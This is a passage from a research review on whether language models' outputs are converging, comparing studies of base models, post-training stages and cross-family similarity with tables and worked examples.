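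Two forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because both are measured against the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from other research. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Suppose two forecasters guess independently of each other and of the truth, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses has a variance of 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. The models forecast better than this, so 0.8 isn't their baseline, but without a human figure from the same 568 questions it is hard to say how much of the 0.77 reflects convergence between the models.

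### Similar content in different words

A single similarity score also hides the ways in which models differ. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, including sentence structure, vocabulary, length, formatting and the way answers open and close. They used 279 of the Infinity-Chat prompts, the set that Jiang and colleagues built from WildChat, with at least 30 answers per model to each. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

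N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

D_intra is the average distance between answers to the same prompt from one model, and D_inter is the same average for answers from two different models. D_random is the average distance between random pairs of answers from all prompts and models. N is 1 if two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

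| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Phrase overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
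| Closing template | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models' answers are similar in content but differ in wording. They find that each model's own way of beginning and ending an answer emerges during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The N of 0.905 for embeddings depends heavily on D_random, which again comes mostly from answers to unrelated prompts. If D_random were 0.25 instead of 0.895, N would be 0.50. Even by embeddings, two models' answers are 74% further apart than one model's own answers. Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances beside it. The low values for openings and closings are easier to interpret. Two models' openings differ almost as much as those of random pairs, while each model's own openings hardly vary.

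Embeddings also miss some similarities that people notice. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Their ratings of meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and at 0.61 with sentence-by-sentence matching. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with their ratings of form. Surveys that rely on embeddings alone therefore measure something closer to shared subject matter than to what a reader would call the same answer.

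The shared content may come from pretraining and the different manners from each company's post-training, but the same pattern would also appear if raters at every company rewarded the same ideas and didn't care how an answer opened.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Two surveys from 2026 seem to disagree about the trend. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered each of the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and ten Alternative Uses prompts once. Patel and colleagues grouped the models into nine successive release periods and, within each period, compared only models from different providers.

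For Alternative Uses, the embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the ordinary chat requests in Infinity-Chat, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the decline from 2025 onward. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each family. The trend was downward every time, so its direction doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

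Qiu and colleagues compared five families of fairly small open-weight models, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite, using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The distance between outputs of the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, so the models became more repetitive. The distance between outputs of different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them, including increases of 169% for closing templates, 78% for vocabulary richness and 9.6% for sentence-by-sentence matching.

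These findings are compatible. Embedding distance between models is the only kind of measure that both surveys used, and it fell in both, by 10% in Qiu and colleagues' survey. The increases are in measures that Patel and colleagues did not use. Two models can come to suggest the same general uses for a brick while the details and wording of their answers become less similar.

The distance between models can also shrink because each model repeats itself more, even if their typical answers get no closer. If every embedding has length one, the average distance between two models' answers equals the average of their within-model distances plus half the squared distance between their mean embeddings. This is another form of the previous section's identity for matching answers. In an invented example, the average within-model distance falls from 0.14 to 0.09 while the second term rises from 0.06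 to 0.09. The distance between the models then falls by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, even though their mean embeddings have moved apart. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, which is too few to measure how much of the decline comes from repetition.

### Why these surveys cannot identify the cause

In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger says the comparison with people began with a hunch that commercial models would be alike because they have all learned from the same internet and all have the same goal. The first reason is the pretraining explanation, and the second is the post-training explanation. The survey supports the prediction that models would be alike but doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

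Testing more finished models or using better measures would not show whether their similarities come from pretraining or post-training, because the same finished models could have come from any number of different starting models. For any finished model p⋆ and any starting model p_ref that gives some probability to the same answers, preference training with the reward r(y) = β log(p⋆(y)/p_ref(y)) turns the starting model into the finished one.

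If two companies' chat models both give the river 80% of the time, their starting models may already have done so, and preference training may have added nothing. Alternatively, both starting models may have given the river 20% of the time, and raters at both companies may have favored it. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.28 over every other answer would be enough to raise the rate to 80%. The finished models have the same probabilities in both cases, so they would get the same scores in every survey.

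Comparing pairs of models could help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training if some pairs had the same pretraining but unrelated post-training, or the reverse. But two models from one company usually share much of both, so Kim and colleagues' figure for a shared developer combines the two effects. The Hugging Face figure for a shared architecture has a similar problem, since models with the same architecture may also have the same base model. Trends over time don't separate the effects either, because companies changed both pretraining and post-training over the same years. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their regression cannot account for hidden links between model families, such as shared training data, common training techniques or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

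Several developers of open-weight models release the base model along with the chat model, so researchers can check directly whether the river was already the most common answer before post-training.

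## Comparisons of base models with their aligned versions

Most comparisons of base models with their aligned versions measure how similar a single model's outputs are to each other, and they usually find that post-training makes those outputs more similar. Only a few test whether different developers' aligned models produce more similar outputs than their base models do.

### Random numbers, games and poems

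In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) kept the base model fixed and varied the post-training. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter base models of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions of each. One was Meta's own chat model, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to the same base models. These were the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimization (DPO), and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

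The simplest task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, though less evenly than a true random number generator's. The aligned models strongly favored 7, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models'. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time, and the SFT version was the least lopsided of the aligned models. The 70B models were all more lopsided than the 8B ones.

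The base models' most common answer was also 7. Meta and the Allen Institute used different post-training, but both amplified a preference that their base models already had. The mixed claim predicts this pattern, in which the favored answer stays the same and the amount of narrowing varies. But people also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number, so either organization's post-training data could have favored it independently of the base model.

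West and Potts raised each aligned 8B model's temperature until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', because much of the extra randomness went into text that wasn't a valid answer.

The results were more mixed when the models had to produce ten random numbers in a row. Most of the 70B aligned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats, as people do. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models also most often produced three, while every aligned model most often produced none.

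Being predictable is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. In hide and seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

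| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, and the SFT version came second in all but one.

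West and Potts also held poetry contests between the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and online workers compared the poems in pairs. The base model won for originality on all four topics, while the aligned models won for pleasantness on all four and for overall preference on three. Preference was correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). With so few poems this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that preference data favors familiar writing.

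The poems about sleep also show that post-training made two models repetitive in different ways. The base model's five poems begin with five different words, while all five of Llama-Instruct's begin with "Softly" and four of Tulu's five begin with "In".

### Preference training after instruction tuning

Some of the best-known evidence doesn't include base models. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback to train 7B models to summarize text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied in wording and, by a neural measure, in meaning. This was early evidence that preference training narrows a model's output, but it doesn't show how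 much SFT had already narrowed it.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied whether a model can stand in for a varied group of people. They simulated individuals by changing the temperature or the prompt, for example by adding a hometown, an age and a job. In one task, 150 simulated people each named a color for each of 199 words, twice. Real people tend to be more consistent with themselves than with each other, and the researchers' score measures the gap between variation within individuals and variation between them. Human participants scored 15.82, higher than any model.

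In the other task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. A statistical model then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most language models, it was much lower.

Murthy and colleagues estimate that preference training lowered the color score by 0.495 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079. Both effects are statistically significant, but the drop in the color score is only about 3% of the human score, so most of the difference between models and people must have another source.

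Nearly all of the study's "non-aligned" models had been through SFT. The one true base model, Llama 2, was excluded from the results because it gave so many invalid answers. The pairs also differ in more than preference training. For instance, Mistral's own instruction-tuned model was paired with Zephyr, which Hugging Face fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Like the summarization study, this study provides evidence about a late part of post-training.

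### Counting only usable answers

Shypula and colleagues measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among good outputs, because varied output can be useless, as random characters are. They compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

The main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described the input to a program but not what the program should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test. In its simplest form, the score was the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

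Suppose a base model and an aligned model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the aligned model writes 30 valid programs, of which 12 are distinct. The base model scores 8/32, or 0.25, while the aligned model scores 12/32, or 0.375, even though it repeats itself far more.

Shypula and colleagues report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in units of their standard deviation. Values above 0.8 count as large. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than base models (*d* = 1.29) and SFT models (*d* = 0.77) because far more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs only, they produced more duplicates than SFT models did (*d* = −1.31).

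For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the stories' quality and similarity. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and the judged difference between them. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than base models (*d* = 1.53), although their stories were judged much less different from one another (*d* = −4.58).

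Quality counts twice in that product, so a gain in quality can outweigh a loss of variety. For example, two stories from a base model with a quality of 0.4 each and a difference of 0.8 between them would score 0.128. Two stories from the aligned version with a quality of 0.9 each and a difference of 0.4 would score 0.324.

The quality ratings may also favor aligned models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine language models as judges of other models' answers to hard exam questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini is an aligned model, so it might similarly favor stories from other aligned models. The programming results don't have this problem, because a computer checked the programs by running them.

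Effective diversity is the right measure for someone who wants many usable programs. It is less informative about convergence, because broken programs and duplicates both add nothing to the score, but only duplicates show that a model's outputs have become less varied. Even when broken programs are excluded, preference training reduces diversity, at least relative to SFT.

### One answer that covers many

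Another objection is that aligned models may put into one answer what base models spread over several. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) that this accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. The terms in the title come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers vary in the same proportions as a given population's. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single response.

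Lake and colleagues compared the 7B Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. The chat model's stance varied less from one answer to the next, but each answer contained more points of view.

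They also checked whether the chat model had lost useful information. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content appeared in a chat answer to the same question. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly repeated what the chat answer covered. Since GPT-4 made both ratings, a bias toward the chat model's kind of helpfulness could have influenced the result.

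Gathering more points into each answer could make rival models more alike without either one losing an idea. Suppose there are ten sensible points to make about a question. Two base models that each mention two points at random will have 0.4 points in common on average. Two aligned models that each mention eight at random will average 6.4 in common. By almost any measure of overlap, post-training has made their answers much more similar, although each model now conveys more than before.

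That may explain some of the similarity in answers to requests for advice. It can't explain agreement on a single metaphor, a random number or the name of a character, because these answers have room for only one choice. For example, an aligned model that answers "time is a river" leaves out other metaphors, such as time as a thief or a weaver.

### Getting an answer out of a base model

Any comparison with a base model has an elicitation problem. The researcher has to write a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation, and the choice of prompt affects how varied the answers are.

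With too little guidance, base models sometimes produce text that isn't an answer. One sample that Lake and colleagues print is a block of JSON, a format for storing data. Such text raises the diversity measured by a similarity score. When Shypula and colleagues measured programs with a neural similarity score, the Llama 3.1 base model looked the most diverse, although very few of its programs ran.

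Discarding invalid output can greatly change how similar a model's responses appear. For example, a base model might answer a request for a metaphor about time with a metaphor only 30% of the time, and that metaphor might always be a river. Two of its outputs would then both contain a river 9% of the time if all outputs count, and 100% of the time if only metaphors count. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly measures how often the model answers the request, while the second measures which answer it prefers.

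Adding more guidance to the prompt introduces a distortion of its own. Lake and colleagues tried the base model with a plain prompt and with URIAL, a prompt that describes a helpful assistant and includes three sample questions with answers. They sampled five answers to each question and measured the share of word stems that pairs of answers had in common.

| | Similarity, controversial questions | Average length in words | Similarity, open-ended requests | Average length in words |
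|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, plain prompt | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Llama 2 base, URIAL prompt | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 0.36 | 355 |

The URIAL prompt closed about a third of the gap between the base model and Llama 2 Chat on the controversial questions, and more than half of it on the open-ended requests, without any training. With only the plain prompt, the whole gap would have seemed to come from post-training.

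It is hard to say whether the URIAL figure is closer to the truth. The prompt may reveal how similar the base model's answers are when it actually answers the questions, but it may also create some of that similarity, because it asks for well-structured, engaging answers and shows three examples. The answers also got longer, and longer texts on the same subject tend to share more words. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-3.5's answers to the controversial questions were the most alike and averaged only 98 words.

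Lake and colleagues also tested whether further prompting could make the base model imitate the chat model. The most successful prompt included a summary of the chat model's own answer to the question. With this prompt, the best of five base answers to the open-ended requests overlapped with the chat answer by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. The base model can therefore produce such answers when told roughly what to write, but this doesn't show that it would favor them otherwise.

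The problem affects the random-number results too. West and Potts note that their prompt wording may have differed slightly for base models, which often need more context than a direct command provides. Samanta and colleagues found that wording can greatly change which digit a base model favors, so an even spread under one prompt may not carry over to another. For this reason, Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of training stages and tested them separately with several kinds of prompt. Shypula and colleagues included base models but repeated the programming test with three prompts: one without examples, one with two examples, and one that also showed step-by-step reasoning.

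### Whether base models from different families are less alike

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that texts from different developers' models were easier to tell apart when the models were aligned than when they were base models. If post-training made the models converge, the aligned versions should be harder to tell apart. The researchers collected 11,000 texts from each of four models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Mistral's 7B model. They trained a classifier on 10,000 texts per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right source 96.3% of the time for the aligned versions and 87.3% of the time for the base versions, compared with 25% for guessing.

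Much of that difference came from one pair, Llama and Qwen. The classifier could distinguish their aligned versions 97.8% of the time but their base versions only 81.7% of the time. For the other five pairs, its accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the base versions. But the gap between aligned and base models was wider when Sun and colleagues altered the texts to find out what the classifier was using.

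| Text given to the classifier | Aligned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting marks only | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarized | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Formatting was a strong clue to which aligned model wrote a text, but a weak one for base models, which mostly write plain text. Aligned models also had distinctive first words, while the base models' most common first words were ordinary words such as "the" and "and". Even summaries of the aligned models' answers were easier to identify than summaries of the base models' texts, so formatting and stock openings don't fully explain the difference.

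These figures are hard to compare because the two groups did different tasks and chose tokens differently. The aligned models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and always chose the most probable next token. The base models continued passages from FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, with some randomness. Always choosing the most probable token makes a model's habits more regular and probably easier to learn. A base model that continues a recipe or a news report also has to follow the style of that page, which would hide some of its own habits.

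Even on identical tasks, being easy to tell apart wouldn't rule out convergence, because two models can become more alike and easier to tell apart at the same time. Suppose two base models choose at random from the same ten metaphors. Their answers match 10% of the time, and a classifier identifies the source correctly only 50% of the time. After post-training, both models use the river metaphor 80% of the time, but for the rest, one always uses the thief and the other the weaver. Their answers now match 64% of the time, yet a classifier can identify the source 60% of the time, because the thief and the weaver each come from only one model.

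Sun and colleagues also ran two fine-tuning experiments that do separate the base model's effect from the SFT data's. They first fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same UltraChat conversations, whose answers came from ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

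So two base models from different developers became nearly indistinguishable after learning from the same answers, while copies of one base model became easy to tell apart when trained on different answers. This is good evidence that SFT data can override any recognizable style a model gets from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about ideas, because the classifier relies heavily on vocabulary and formatting. The copies trained on Llama's and Gemma's answers might still have favored the same metaphor for time.

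Comparing models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests avoids the influence of style. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that this increase is steeper among pairs of instruction-tuned models than among pairs of base models. Unlike the classifier results, this suggests that post-training makes models more similar, or at least that it does so increasingly as models improve.

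Their measure, called CAPA, begins with the chance that two models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. It then adjusts for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. It therefore counts agreement on a tempting wrong option as similarity between the models, a problem that Jo and colleagues raised about other measures of shared errors.

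CAPA also rises when models become more confident in the same answers. Suppose two base models always have the same favorite among four options, and that favorite is right on half the questions. Each model gives its favorite a probability of 0.4 and the other options 0.2 each. Their observed agreement is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. The average probability of the right answer is 0.3, so the expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7²/3 ≈ 0.253, and CAPA's κ is only 0.04. Now suppose post-training raises the favorite to 0.91 and lowers the others to 0.03 each. The same calculation gives a κ of 0.75, although neither model has changed its favorite on any question.

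In this hypothetical case, the models learned their shared mistakes in pretraining, and post-training only made them produce those mistakes more consistently. A steeper rise among instruction-tuned pairs could come from this sharpening or from post-training that teaches models the same new mistakes. Comparing the base models' highest-ranked options would help to distinguish these explanations.

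## Tracing similarity through each stage of post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version measures the combined effect of every post-training stage. To find out which stage makes a model repetitive, or makes two models alike, researchers need the versions saved between stages (checkpoints), which most developers never release.

The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints from several stages of post-training. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists downloadable checkpoints for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each size has one checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one from after direct preference optimization (DPO) and one from after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The institute also released the training data and code, as it did for Olmo 3. Each checkpoint continues from an earlier one, so researchers can measure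 what a single stage changed and look up the data used in that stage.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model. Three are from the reasoning line, Think, and three from the direct-answer line, Instruct, with one for each post-training stage. The other six, called RL-Zero, came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for math, code, following precise instructions or general requests.

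The 15 tasks range from summarizing news and solving math problems to writing stories and discussing contested values. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and the main measure of diversity is the average embedding distance between those answers. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

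| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both keep about a third of the base model's diversity, but they lose the rest at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the SFT data, since two models wrote all of Think's example answers while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

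That may be right, but the two lines also had different starting points. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, because this "warm-start" improved the results. The −38 in the table is therefore the net effect of two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored 24 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show what Instruct's data would have done to the base model directly, but it does show that more SFT can make a repetitive model less repetitive.

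The averages also hide a difference between tasks that matters for open-ended requests.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Real users' requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
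| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |

Instruct's large losses at DPO came from tasks such as summarization, math and TruthfulQA. On the first four tasks, which most resemble a request for a metaphor, most of Instruct's total loss came at SFT, as Think's did.

Despite RL-Zero's 93%, reinforcement learning can evidently narrow a model's answers to a kind of request when it changes how the model responds to it. On Alpaca, GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the RL-Zero variant trained on general requests to the base model's 77% of the time, and that variant kept only 49% of the base model's diversity. On stories, the judge preferred the RL-Zero models' writing to the base model's only about half the time, so these models may have kept their diversity because training hardly changed how they write.

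### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes the model no longer makes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If the loss came entirely from removing mistakes, diversity among the correct answers would stay the same. The figures below compare the base model with the finished Instruct model on three of these tasks: instructions that a program can check (IFEval), grade-school math (GSM8K) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

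| | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary figures are slightly lower, but the tasks rank in the same order. On HumanEval, most of the base model's programs failed, and these failures accounted for nearly all of its extra variety. On IFEval, the correct answers themselves became much more alike.

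This method doesn't work for stories or metaphors, which have no correct answer. IFEval is probably the best evidence for these tasks, because an instruction such as "use at least three paragraphs" leaves the content open. If so, most of the narrowing on open-ended requests is a real loss of variety.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the Think models' answers are alike because of the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not because the models reason before answering. They tested this by inserting an empty block of reasoning at the start of each reply, which made the model answer directly. For stories, the average distance between answers rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. For questions about contested values, it rose only from 0.091 to 0.102.

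They also write that suppressing the reasoning recovers diversity "in no case", but their summarization results contradict this. For summaries of Reddit posts, doing so doubled the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. The share that the judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the recovered variety may be poor summaries. The conclusion still holds for the open-ended tasks.

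### How much preference training adds after SFT

Fortier and colleagues used the same 100 open-ended prompts, sampling settings and embedding model as the *Artificial Hivemind* survey. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each post-trained checkpoint and measured how similar each model's answers were to one another.

| Average within-model similarity | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
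| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers are already strikingly similar after SFT and that the later stages make them only modestly more so. This conclusion fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3. DPO reduced the variety of answers, measured as one minus their similarity, by 13% to 15% for the two Olmo models and by about a third for the two Tulu models.

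The Tulu scores after SFT are also less striking compared with the stricter baseline from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that express different ideas. The smaller Tulu model's answers after SFT averaged 0.706, about as similar as answers with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the prompts aren't identical, but it suggests that much of this model's repetition of ideas arose during DPO.

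Fortier and colleagues also ranked the prompts by how similar a model's answers to each one were. The rankings at successive stages correlated at 0.870 to 0.994, so almost the same prompts had the most uniform answers after SFT and at later stages. The researchers take this to mean that DPO and RLVR raise overall similarity without changing which prompts produce it.

However, the stable rankings don't show that a model's most common answer stayed the same. A model that switched from always answering "river" to always answering "thief" would score about the same at both stages. Some prompts, such as the one that asks for a sentence ending with the word "apple", also restrict the answer more than others regardless of training.

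All of these checkpoints come from the Allen Institute. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examines a different set, which includes Mistral's 7B base model and Hugging Face's Zephyr, which was built on it. Each version answered each of 200 questions ten times, and a program grouped answers that shared enough words. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 for the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO.

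The paper names DPO as the main cause because the share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from zero to 1.5% at SFT, then to 4.0% at DPO. But SFT and DPO reduced the number of groups by almost the same amount. Grouping answers by shared words puts two river metaphors in separate groups if their wording differs, so these figures probably understate how often the model repeated an idea.

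### Consistent mistakes

Begin and colleagues looked at mistakes instead of wording. They had copies of the same model choose between one true and one false answer to each TruthfulQA question, then calculated how strongly the copies' errors were correlated. For Tulu 3 8B, the correlation was 0.56 after SFT, 0.80 after DPO and 0.83 after RLVR. For the 70B model, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75 with DPO.

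They also tested two Llama 3 8B checkpoints from Princeton, an SFT model and the same model after DPO. The correlation rose from 0.18 before DPO to 0.64 after it. However, the SFT model was right only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its low correlation may partly reflect guesswork.

Because the copies are identical apart from random sampling, these correlations measure within-model similarity. Let *e* be the chance that a model gets a particular question wrong, and let ē be the average of *e* over all the questions. If two copies answer independently, the expected correlation between their errors is

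ρ = Var(e) / [ē(1 − ē)].

If a model is right two thirds of the time, the correlation is 0 when it has a two-thirds chance on every question and 1 when it always gets the same two thirds right and the rest wrong. The Tulu 8B model's accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.7% with DPO, so the main change was that it answered each question more consistently, whether rightly or wrongly.

Greater consistency within each model can raise the correlation between different models. For models A and B, the formula becomes

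ρ_AB = r · √(ρ_A · ρ_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' chances of error across the questions. It is high if A and B find the same questions difficult.

Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between different models only for finished chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families. The correlation averaged 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of one model, which implies an *r* of about 0.59. Suppose two models had that *r* both before and after DPO, and DPO raised each one's ρ from 0.56 to 0.80, as it did for Tulu. The correlation between them would then rise from 0.33 to 0.47, even though the same questions would still be difficult for each model.

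That calculation shows only what could happen, because Begin and colleagues did not follow different models through the stages. They attribute the 0.40 baseline to pretraining, but all four chat models had also been through post-training, which could account for part of that figure.

### Two models at the same stage

Qiu and colleagues compared two models stage by stage, matching the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B with those of Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 263 open-ended prompts with at least 30 usable answers from every model. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO (a 32% reduction) and 0.164 after RLVR (a further 5%). Sentence-by-sentence matching and the two measures of shared wording also showed the models becoming more alike.

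Preference training made the content of the two models' answers more similar, but the models remained easy to tell apart by their presentation. Each model acquired its own way of opening, closing and formatting an answer during SFT. By the end of RLVR, the two differed even more in their use of headers and in their stock openings and closings, although they had become more alike in how densely they used lists.

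These figures don't show whether SFT brought the two models closer. Qiu and colleagues had to show the base models three example answers to get usable responses. Even then, they discarded 18% to 24% of the responses when the examples had no formatting, and about 9% when they had formatting. They therefore treat the base models as a reference point rather than a first stage. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because under the post-training explanation the models could converge at SFT as well as at DPO.

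### Post-training data the two models share

Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 have base models from different developers, but the same institute post-trained both. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the institute adapted Tulu 3's SFT data for Olmo 2, partly by removing non-English examples. Ettinger and colleagues then built the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, starting with 100,000 examples from a mix based on Olmo 2's.

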